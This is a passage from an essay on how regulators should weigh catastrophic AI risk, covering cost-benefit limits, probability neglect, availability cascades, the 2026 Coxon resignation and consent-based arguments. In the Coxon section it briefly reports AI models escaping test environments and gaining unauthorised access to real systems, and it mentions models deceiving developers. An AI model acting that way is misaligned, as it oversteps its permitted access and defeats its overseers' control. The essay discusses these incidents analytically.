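Insulating officials from politics has drawbacks too. An official whom voters cannot remove has less reason to pander to a passing scare, but voters are also stuck with that official if the work is bad. Insulation does not guarantee neutral methods either. A 2019 review of a later Sunstein book, in a magazine published by the London School of Economics, argued that politics affects how governments carry out cost-benefit analysis.

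### Catastrophic AI risk without accident statistics

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so experts have no accident rate to work from and must rely on tests of what models can do, smaller incidents, and theories about how more capable systems will behave. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, found no public regulatory assessment in the United States that tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

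Phillips-Robins nevertheless thinks that regulators should start with numerical probabilities. Officials who decline to give a probability still have to permit a technology or restrict it, and either choice makes sense only on some assumption about how likely disaster is. Either choice may also lead to grave harm, since AI could cause a catastrophe but could also help to cure serious diseases. A regulator therefore could not decide between them by following a rule against taking any chance of disaster.

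Without a precise estimate, a regulator can still calculate how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. That requires a monetary value for human extinction. The American judge Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum. Valuing each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives at $5 million gives $40,000 trillion, which is more than 300 years of world output. If a safety rule for AI cost $200 billion, it would need to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 3,000 at Posner's figure, or by 1 in 200,000 at the higher one. If experts agreed that the rule would cut the chance by more than 1 in 3,000, the regulator could adopt it without choosing between the two values. If the likely reduction lay between the two thresholds, the decision would depend on which value the regulator used.

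Willingness to pay probably cannot supply that value. Zubler notes that people will accept a small risk of death for money, but almost nobody would accept certain death for any sum, because they could not spend it. So a figure drawn from small risks does not scale up to the loss of everyone. People can still meaningfully say what they would pay to make extinction slightly less likely, but their answers would mostly reflect the value they place on their own lives and those of people they know. Future generations cannot pay anything, and Sunstein says that how to count them in cost-benefit analysis is unresolved. Willingness to pay therefore gives, at best, a minimum estimate of that value.

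Expected-loss calculations also give strange results when losses are this large. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if extreme outcomes are likely enough, standard assumptions about people's dislike of risk can make the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. Capping the loss at extinction avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap. Tiny probabilities can also dominate the result. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and that suggestion alone could justify a ban if the analyst places a high enough value on human survival.

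Phillips-Robins concludes that regulators should not rely on such calculations alone and should also have to give a plausible case in words for their proposals. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein likewise supplements his usual attention to costs and benefits with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. For AI, regulators would have to explain how a model could cause a catastrophe, why existing safeguards might fail and what the proposed limit would change. Experts are best placed to write most of that explanation, but legislators and citizens can question it in a way they could not question a bare probability.

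## Probability neglect and availability cascades as objections to regulation driven by fear

Breyer and Sunstein's case for insulating regulators from public opinion rests partly on psychology. A regulator has some reason to listen if people fear a technology because nobody asked for their consent, but much less reason if they fear it because they have ignored how unlikely the harm is, or because everyone around them is afraid. Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for ignoring how likely a harm is. He and the economist Timur Kuran call the self-reinforcing spread of a belief an "availability cascade". Both ideas grew out of disputes over chemicals, nuclear waste and air travel, and people now make similar arguments against regulating AI.

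### Probability neglect

Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and give little weight to how likely it is, even when they know the probability. This is different from misjudging the probability, as someone might who thinks plane crashes are common because a recent one comes easily to mind.

His main evidence is a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the outcome was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and for others it was a $20 penalty. Each person saw only one probability.

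| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payments to avoid losing money rose roughly in line with the risk, but the median payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half when the chance of it was 99 times as high.

Sunstein treats this as a sign that people overreact to small risks, but the figures could equally mean that they underreact to large ones. Someone who pays $7 to escape a 1% chance values avoiding a certain shock at $700, and at that rate should pay $693 to escape a 99% chance. Someone who pays $10 to escape a 99% chance should pay about 10 cents to escape a 1% chance. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment does not show which group was wrong.

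Another reason for caution is that nobody in the experiment paid anything or faced a real shock. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov also argued in 2010 that emotion may not be the cause, because people can easily multiply $20 by 1% but have no obvious way to multiply a shock by 1%. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated a companion experiment from the same 2001 paper, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. It did not find the original effect.

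Sunstein's own experiment used a more realistic choice, modelled on the EPA's decision about arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some students read only that the disease was cancer, while others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports the results of the same test at Harvard. The table gives average payments, with medians in brackets.

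| Students and description of the cancer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 ($200) | $250 ($100) | 1.2 |

Under standard economic theory, people should pay about ten times as much to remove a risk that is ten times as large. No group came close to that ratio, and the students who read the vivid description responded least to the difference in risk. But the evidence that vividness made them less responsive is weak. At Chicago the gap between the plain and vivid groups was not statistically significant, and one of the Harvard groups had only 13 students. The answer sheet may also have understated how much students responded to the larger risk. Its highest option was "$800 or more",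 but a student willing to pay $100 to remove the smaller risk should have offered about $1,000 to remove the larger one.

There is better evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities in general. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered to pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Most people have never had to distinguish between probabilities this small.

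This also complicates cost-benefit analysis, which often relies on what people say they would pay. The Chicago students' answers to the plain description imply that preventing one case of cancer is worth $71 million at the smaller risk but $19 million at the larger one.

Sunstein uses probability neglect to challenge Slovic's view that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. One of his examples is a study in which Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. At identical levels of risk, people felt more threatened by the waste and were readier to act against it. This gap was about as large as a 4,000-fold difference in risk would produce. The readiness to act might be reasonable, since a company is responsible for the waste and nobody is responsible for the radon, but this explains less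 well why people felt more threatened. Showing them how the risk compared with normal background levels reduced the gap, but only to about what a 2,000-fold difference in risk would produce.

Sunstein thinks a rule that calms people's fear may be justified if the relief is worth the cost. He objects to agencies that follow the public in neglecting the probability of harm.

### How an availability cascade works

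*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains why millions of people come to fear the same hazard in the same month, which probability neglect, a fact about individuals, does not explain. The explanation combines two kinds of social influence with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind.

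People also learn from one another. Suppose a waste dump is harmless, and residents check it in turn with a home test that is right 70% of the time. They have no other evidence except the verdicts of earlier residents, which everyone hears. There is a 9% chance that the first two tests both wrongly indicate danger. If they do, the third resident should call the dump dangerous whatever her own test shows, because two results outweigh one. Every later resident is in the same position, so a visitor who meets 100 worried residents would have the evidence of only two tests.

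The residents in this example are honest and reasonable, but in real disputes people also protect their reputations. A resident who doubts that the dump is dangerous may keep quiet or pretend to agree, so as not to seem callous about sick children. Her neighbours then hear from one fewer doubter and become more confident that the dump is dangerous, which makes it harder for the next doubter to speak. Officials face the same pressure, since few want to be known for playing down a threat to children. Over time, some people who were pretending come to believe what they say.

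Activists, companies, journalists and officials can deliberately set off an availability cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call those who do "availability entrepreneurs". They pick out vivid incidents, keep publicizing them and make opponents look heartless or corrupt. Many are sincere, and they often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems.

A public reaction turns into a cascade when people become afraid because others are. A sudden reaction can also happen without a cascade. If millions of people hear about a plane crash and each becomes afraid of flying, they are all responding to the same news.

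### Love Canal and Alar

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with earth and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years. In 1978, the EPA confirmed low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in nearby basements but said the levels were not a threat.

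Newspaper stories about sick children alarmed Lois Gibbs, a resident, who went door to door and organised her neighbours. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked that pregnant women and children under two leave temporarily. The other families asked why they should stay. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. According to Kuran and Sunstein, anyone who questioned the evidence by this point risked being accused of a cover-up.

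In May 1980 newspapers reported a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Some residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up waste sites across the country, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to it.

The chromosome study turned out to be badly flawed. In 1982 the EPA analysed 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and reported no evidence of contamination in the evacuated area, and the state's follow-up studies found no abnormal trends in residents' health. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had shown that the site ever posed a significant risk. Later research suggests that judgment was slightly too confident. State health department studies published around 2010 found that former residents'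 overall cancer rate was close to normal, but that women living in the area before the evacuation had more premature births than expected. The families had also moved away, so their later health cannot show what would have happened if they had stayed. The residents' worst fears were probably exaggerated, but some of their concern may have been justified.

The dispute over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, is easier to quantify. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used early results from rodent tests to estimate that Alar would give cancer to about 1 in 4,200 of the preschool children exposed to it, or between 4,700 and 6,200 children. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. NRDC had planned for the public to hear the message repeatedly from many outlets.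 Shops and schools removed apples, growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market.

The EPA put the risk at 1 in 111,000 and later at 1 in 250,000, about 60 times lower than NRDC's figure. A United Nations panel thought even that was too high, while two public health scientists, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, defended the science behind the campaign. At the EPA's later figure, with the same number of children exposed, Alar would have caused roughly 80 to 100 cases of cancer. So NRDC greatly overstated the risk, but parents who knew the EPA's figure could still have decided that a slightly better apple harvest was not worth the risk.

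### Kuran and Sunstein's remedies

Kuran and Sunstein wanted to slow cascades down so that officials would have time to check the facts. They proposed a congressional committee that would compare risks of all kinds and have some control over spending on them. Agencies would have to submit their evidence to outside scientists and weigh costs against benefits. The White House office that reviews regulations would gain the power to set priorities, much as Breyer had proposed for his central group. A public website would list the probability of each risk, explain any disagreement among scientists, and publish anonymous polls so that people who had been hiding their doubts could see how many others shared them.

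These institutions would resist false alarms and also draw attention to serious risks that the public was ignoring. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the United States could save another 60,000 lives a year by spending the same money differently.

Kuran and Sunstein's most doubtful proposal concerns laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread false statements about a product. They tentatively defend such laws but admit that the threat of a lawsuit might also silence people who know about a real danger.

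### The Coxon post

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" (AI that is far more capable than people and can improve itself) and "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his announcement had 169 million views by 13 September.

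Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Two other safety researchers at the company backed Coxon's account. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

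Lichtenberg (2026) suggested in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the spread of Coxon's post may have been an availability cascade. Coxon's message was not new. Jan Leike gave a very similar warning when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in two days. A difference in the argument can't explain why Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. Lichtenberg thinks that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive by September, and that a cascade may then have begun for fairly arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts shared the post first.

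But new evidence for the same argument had emerged since 2024. PBS noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents made a warning about losing control of AI more believable. Coxon had also given up shares in Anthropic to make his warning. He told Axios that he left two months before they would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value.

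Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, added a different kind of information by confirming what a former colleague had said about beliefs inside the company. Specialists already knew that some researchers gave such figures, but millions of other people were hearing it for the first time. It was reasonable for them to worry more, even though the technology had not changed that week.

### How to tell a cascade from an update

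The number of views can't show whether the reaction was a cascade, because it only counts how often X displayed the post, and some of the people who saw it must have disagreed or scrolled past. An experiment would be a better test. One group would read Coxon's post on its own, a second would also see its view count, and a third would see the post with Hubinger's reply but no view count. If the view count alone made people think extinction more likely, they would be copying the crowd. If only Hubinger's reply had that effect, they would be responding to someone with relevant knowledge.

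Researchers could also compare what people say in public with what they say anonymously. If people sound more frightened in public, they are probably protecting their reputations. How people respond to later evidence would be another sign. Someone who has learned something real about AI should become less worried if independent testers find that the safeguards work, and more worried if they find that models can evade them. At Love Canal, the fear continued long after scientists had rejected the studies that helped spread it.

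Probability neglect needs a separate test from availability cascades, because a person can ignore probabilities without adopting other people's beliefs. Researchers could tell randomly chosen groups that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%, and then ask how strictly governments should regulate. Much the same answer from all three groups would be evidence of neglect.

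The insiders' agreement also needs checking, because Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments. Their views are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which spread within a small community without affecting outsiders, and a close-knit research field is a likely place for one. Companies could reduce the problem by asking each researcher privately for an estimate, with reasons, before the group discusses it.

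Concern for reputation may also have suppressed alarm before September. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public had been hearing less concern than insiders felt. Kuran and Sunstein give global warming as a possible example of this pattern. If people treat those who warn about it as fanatics, others who agree will keep quiet. A prominent resignation can then lead many people to voice concern they already had, which would look much like a new panic from outside.

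### The case that AI alarm is a panic

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the best-known defender of this view, called the fear of AI a moral panic in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI has no reason to want to kill anyone because it is not a living thing shaped by evolution. He also complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no test that could prove them wrong. In his account, the campaign for regulation includes both sincere believers and companies that would profit from rules that keep out competitors.

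His supporters can point to some recent events. Hubinger's reply came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a blunder or a way of using fear to advertise the company's technology. Frightening people who can do little in response also has a downside. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

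Andreessen's arguments are weaker than his observation about motives. An AI system could do great harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, even if it didn't hate people and wasn't alive. His complaint about testing is partly fair, because nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction against past cases. But researchers can test for many of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as models deceiving their developers or escaping from controlled environments. The incidents in the summer of 2026 were evidence about one of these steps.

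His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI companies and has funded a political group that campaigns against strict AI rules. This is a reason to check his claims carefully, just as Anthropic's share sale is a reason to check Hubinger's, but neither conflict of interest shows that the man is wrong.

In *Availability Cascades*, an essay that doesn't mention AI, Andreessen writes that nobody can judge how important a topic is from the size of the cascade around it. He is right, so the scale of the reaction to Coxon is no evidence that the danger is imaginary. He adds that startup founders are also trying to start cascades, in favour of their products. Investors' excitement about AI could spread the same way as fear of it.

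### Limits of the objection

An accusation of probability neglect makes most sense when the probability is small and someone knows roughly what it is, as in the arsenic study, where Sunstein could tell his students exactly how large the risk was. Neither condition clearly holds for catastrophic AI risk. Some insiders put the chance at 10% or more, and a calm person who believed them would be very worried. To show that the public is overreacting, a critic has to argue that those estimates are far too high, and research on how people respond to electric shocks cannot settle that dispute about AI.

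The estimates would have to be far too high for the expected deaths to be small. If Hubinger's figure of 10% were 60 times too high, as the EPA later judged NRDC's figure for Alar to be, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 600. With 8 billion people alive, that is still about 13 million expected deaths. This calculation doesn't show that 10% is a good estimate, and Axios points out that insiders may use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

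Sunstein allows an exception when nobody can assign a probability. People in that position "might do well to focus on the worst case", he writes, in line with the maximin rule. Whether AI falls under this exception depends on how little experts know. But a critic who says the probability of catastrophe is unknowable cannot also accuse the public of ignoring that probability.

People who ignore probabilities can also worry too little. In one study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to more than 1 in 100. If each new AI model carries a small chance of disaster, people might similarly treat every release as safe, and each release that caused no harm would seem to confirm their view.

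Cascades can also spread complacency. Kuran and Sunstein note that the same process can hide serious dangers and cause many early deaths. If the first reports about a hazard are reassuring, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, and people with contrary evidence may keep it to themselves.

A belief can spread through a cascade and still be true. Kuran and Sunstein cite second-hand smoke as an example of a rapid change in opinion. In the 1970s few Americans thought it harmful, and by 1999 most did. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that many people seriously exaggerated the risk. In 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes heart disease and lung cancer, and that no level of exposure is free of risk.

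The objection therefore gives regulators good reason to check a frightening claim before acting on it, but not to dismiss it. Several of Kuran and Sunstein's remedies would suit AI. Independent scientists could review the evidence from the summer's incidents, and an anonymous survey of AI companies' staff would show whether Coxon was right about what they say in private. However, checking takes time, and the delay could do harm if the danger is real and growing quickly. Even with better evidence, someone would still have to decide how much risk to allow. Kuran and Sunstein reject purely technocratic government and write that judgments about a risk's significance "are better made democratically than by experts".

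## The argument that the public's values should count

Kuran and Sunstein distrust public fears but still want democratic bodies to judge how much a risk matters. Defenders of the democratic view give three reasons: nobody may put others in serious danger without a justification those people could accept, citizens have an equal claim to settle questions of value, and people who live with a hazard often know things about it that experts miss. These arguments are independent, and they do not all give the public the same role.

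### Consent

The argument from consent has four steps:

1. Everyone has a claim that others not put them at serious risk.
2. A larger benefit to somebody else does not override that claim. The person at risk must have good reason to accept the arrangement.
3. Whether she has good reason depends partly on what she values.
4. A regulator who sets a risk tolerance must therefore consider the values of the people at risk, and cannot just add up costs and benefits.

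The first step is plausible because playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger is wrong even if the gun doesn't fire. A right against risk could explain why, whereas a right against harm cannot, as Smith points out, because the stranger isn't harmed.

For the second step, Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Not everyone will agree, but if the repairman volunteers, most of the objection disappears while the expected deaths stay the same, so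 his consent must matter in some way that expected deaths don't measure.

An obvious objection is that nobody could do anything if every risk needed consent. My neighbour's driving slightly raises my chance of dying, and so does the smoke from her coal fire. If each of us could veto such risks, Hansson writes, we would create "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

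McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that a right against risk can be real without being absolute. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, although she doubted that people have such a right. Suppose you will die without a small dose of a drug, and the only person who has any is away on holiday. You may take it, but you owe her for it afterwards, which suggests that her right still counted. McCarthy applies the same reasoning to risk, arguing that the more danger an action imposes on someone, measured as the harm multiplied by its probability, the more good it has to do. A little pleasure is enough to justify a Sunday drive that gives a roadside resident a 1 in a million chance of death. Exposing her to intense radiation would normally need her consent, however much others gained.

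McCarthy has a good example against the simpler answer of recognising a right only against high risks. Smith wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he tips it into a pond, one neighbour will face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a 1 in a million chance. A rule that counts only the larger individual risk as high would forbid the pond and permit the river, even though dumping the chemical in the river would kill one person on average. A regulator who limits only the risk to each individual could make the same mistake with a technology that reaches everyone.

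McCarthy does not say how much good is enough, which is the number a regulator needs. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm argues that the paralysis problem looks fatal to a right against risk until someone can explain where the morally relevant threshold lies.

### Hypothetical consent and compensation

Many philosophers replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, which is based on the rules people would agree to under fair conditions. Traditional versions require unanimous agreement. Fried (2015) explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that this requirement prevents anyone from justifying one person's loss simply by adding up other people's gains.

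Hansson doubts that people would agree. A cautious person might want the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while another might risk a worse outcome for a better average. If we assume they all follow the same rule, that rule settles the matter and their agreement adds nothing. It also matters when we ask them. Suppose ten million people use a road that gives each a 1 in a million chance of death. Beforehand, all of them may gain from having the road. Afterwards, about ten of them are dead, and no convenience to the others seems to match what the dead lost. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging from the later standpoint as a view worth taking seriously, but concedes that doing so seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

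Hansson's own proposal starts from the rule that nobody should face a risk unless she herself gains more from it than she stands to lose. That rule would stop other people from driving near her, so he lets people exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you. He also allows more complicated exchanges, in which I live near a factory whose products you use and you live near one whose products I use. Finally, he requires the system to be fair, because a society could otherwise give its lower class all the dangerous jobs and still leave them slightly better off than they would be on their own. Under the full proposal, others may expose a person to a risk only within a fair system of shared risks that leaves her better off.

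Hansson's rule solves much of the paralysis problem, but an official could apply it without consulting anyone. The consent argument therefore needs its third step to give the public a say. A researcher at Stockholm University argues that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on her own attitude to risk, which is evidence of how much she values what she might lose. If so, officials have to find out what people's attitudes are. They would still have to choose one limit for people whose attitudes differ.

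Compensation is another way to let useful but risky activities continue. Endörfer expects it to play a very important part in any compromise between banning them and leaving victims to bear the losses. McCarthy compares paying everyone who is put at risk with promising to compensate fully anyone who is actually harmed. For a 1 in 10,000 risk, paying everyone would take about 10,000 times as many payments. The promise also works when nobody knows the probability, which would be useful for AI. If a company's model wrongly cancels someone's insurance, the company can put her back where she was without having estimated the chance of the error, but it cannot do that for someone its model has killed.

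### Political equality

People who reject individual rights against risk can still object to experts setting the limit. They can argue that how much risk to tolerate is partly a question of value, and that technical knowledge gives nobody special authority over other people's values. On this view, since people disagree and the same limit has to cover them all, the fairest way to choose it is to give everyone an equal say, directly or through representatives.

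In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that everyone should have an equal say. Everyone's judgment is fallible, he argues, and tends to favour their own interests and experience. If a small group decides for everyone, the rest have good reason to think that their interests count for less, even if the group means well. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people may know better than others what a government ought to do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He argues that power over people needs a justification they could accept from any reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people would not agree on who the moral experts are.

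This suggests another explanation for the EPA's finding that people feared hazardous waste sites more than indoor radon. Sunstein attributed much of the gap to mistakes. Fiorino (1989), an adviser at the agency, accepted that radon was the greater danger but thought the public was using different criteria, such as whether a waste site would damage a community. If he is right, an expert who overrules the residents is replacing their values with his own rather than correcting an error.

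One serious objection is that most people know very little about AI. This is a bigger problem for Estlund's view than for Christiano's. Estlund does not think fairness is enough, since tossing a coin is also fair, so he also requires that democratic decisions tend to be better than chance.

Defenders can reply that citizens need not understand how a model works to decide how large a chance of disaster is worth taking, just as patients can choose surgery without knowing how to operate. But patients need to know roughly how likely the operation is to kill them and what will happen if they refuse it. Few voters have comparable information about AI, so experts would have to supply it. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* reviews the work of Harvey Brooks, who wanted experts to estimate the consequences and lay people to represent society's values to them. Brooks thought referendums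 unsuitable because the people deciding should have time to study the issue, access to experts and some protection from lobbying. He preferred something like a jury. Elected representatives are a more familiar option, and they have staff and can call witnesses. Laird (1993) observed that public participation had already become normal in decisions about nuclear plants, toxic chemicals and hazardous waste, so technical difficulty evidently does not rule it out.

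Majorities can also impose risks on minorities. Suppose a region votes 600,000 to 400,000 to build a dam, and the 400,000 all live below it. Everyone had an equal vote, but the people who could drown if the dam failed were outvoted by people who wanted its electricity. Christiano accepts that a majority has no authority to violate basic rights, so he could say that the vote is binding only if the dam is safe enough for the people below. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people power in proportion to their stake in a decision. That would help the people below the dam, but someone would first have to measure the stakes, which would again mean relying on experts' risk estimates.

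### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The argument from knowledge concerns facts more than values. Risk estimates and safety rules depend on assumptions about how people live and work, and those people may know that an assumption is false. If officials never ask them, the mistake remains in the estimate or rule.

The standard example comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where storms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland pastures. On 20 June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst areas for three weeks. According to Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the government chose three weeks because lambs lose half the caesium in their bodies about every 12 days, so a lamb at three times the legal limit would fall below it in that time if it ate no more caesium.

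The lambs did eat more caesium. The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay, which traps caesium, but the hills have acid, peaty soil, where it stays mobile and passes back into the grass. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended in June 2012, 26 years after the accident. The restrictions had at first covered about 9,000 farms and a fifth of all sheep in the United Kingdom.

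For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne interviewed farmers and found that officials had repeatedly ignored what the farmers knew. Scientists fenced sheep into separate plots to test whether spreading the mineral bentonite on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there was so little of it that, as one farmer said, the flocks would have reduced it "to a desert in days".

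Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known about the mistake about the soil and had warned the government, so officials could have avoided it by listening to a different group of experts. Wynne does not credit the farmers with discovering the mistake, and the case does not show that they understood the radiation better than the scientists did.

The farmers' suspicions about the nearby Sellafield nuclear site were partly right. Scientists insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, because the ratio of its two isotopes matched fresh reactor fuel. They later admitted that only about half did, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the site. But some farmers based their view on seeing steam from the cooling towers drift onto the contaminated hills, which is poor evidence. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*,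 a sceptical review of a book that includes Wynne's research, stressed how hard local people found the science.

The restrictions ended after both groups had contributed. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them, and in 1997 they and other local interests explained why most of the proposed alternatives to monitoring would not work. Then experts calculated the radiation dose that people would get from eating the lamb. It averaged less than a tenth of the public limit, even for the people most exposed.

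In a 1990 article, Fiorino gave three reasons for public participation: citizens have a right to influence decisions that affect them, their judgments can be as sound as those of experts, and taking part makes them more likely to accept the result. The sheep farmers are good evidence for the second reason, at least on matters they dealt with every day. But they were experts without formal credentials, so their case supports consulting a wider range of experts more than following a national majority. For AI, the equivalents might be nurses who know that staff on a busy ward won't double-check a chatbot's advice, or grid engineers who know which safety procedures people skip, though nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

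### Consent to a risk of extinction

The usual replies to the paralysis problem are much weaker when the risk is that everyone dies. Someone who dislikes living below a dam can at least try to move, but moving to another country would not reduce a risk of extinction. People also don't impose this risk on one another the way drivers do, since a farmer in Kenya does nothing to Californians that compares with building a dangerous AI system.

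Hansson adds that calculations of expected deaths lose one of their main justifications when the threat is to all human life. Choosing the lowest expected number of road deaths is a fairly safe way to save lives, because good and bad luck even out over thousands of accidents. Good luck in other decisions could not offset the loss of all human life, even if people made every one of those decisions by the same method.

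The benefits would also be unequal. Suppose an AI system had a 1% chance of killing everyone within a year but would halve the death rate from a serious disease if all went well. A patient with a 90% chance of dying of that disease this year should be eager to take the risk. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying this year would see her risk of death rise about elevenfold. She seems to have little reason to accept that unless she cares a great deal about the patient or expects to need the treatment herself.

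McCarthy's promise to compensate the victims is worthless if nobody survives to pay or receive the money. Developers or governments could pay people in advance instead. The table shows what paying in advance would cost at the $5 million per life that Sunstein cites.

| Chance of extinction | Payment to each person | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $400 trillion |
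| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $4 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | half a cent | $40 million |

The top row comes to more than three years of world output. The sums are crude. Poor people might accept less because they need the money more, though that is hardly a good reason to endanger them, and many parents would want far more because their children would die too. But the table shows that taking consent seriously doesn't require forbidding every conceivable risk of extinction, though it would make anything like a 1% chance extremely hard to justify.

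*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, by the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm, takes the stricter view that it is wrong to risk more harm than people could realistically repair. Nobody could repair extinction, but if the principle has no minimum probability, it might forbid a project that carried a tiny risk of extinction even when the project removed a much larger one.

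Delaying AI could also lead to deaths, if AI would have cured diseases. But someone who accepts the consent argument would not see these deaths as morally equivalent to deaths caused by AI, because declining to build a risky machine does not impose cancer on anyone.

### Whether a national vote could authorise the risk

Suppose the United States held a referendum on allowing an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, and 70% of voters said yes. Those who voted no would at least have had an equal say, though under the consent argument the majority would still need to justify gambling with their lives. Everyone outside the country, about 96% of the world's population, would face the same danger without a vote. American voters have no more right to accept that danger for them than villagers upstream have to approve a dam that could drown the next village.

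Other governments could agree by treaty on their people's behalf. This would give foreigners some representation, though imperfectly, because many governments are unelected and majorities outvote minorities under the elected ones. Parents can similarly speak for their children.

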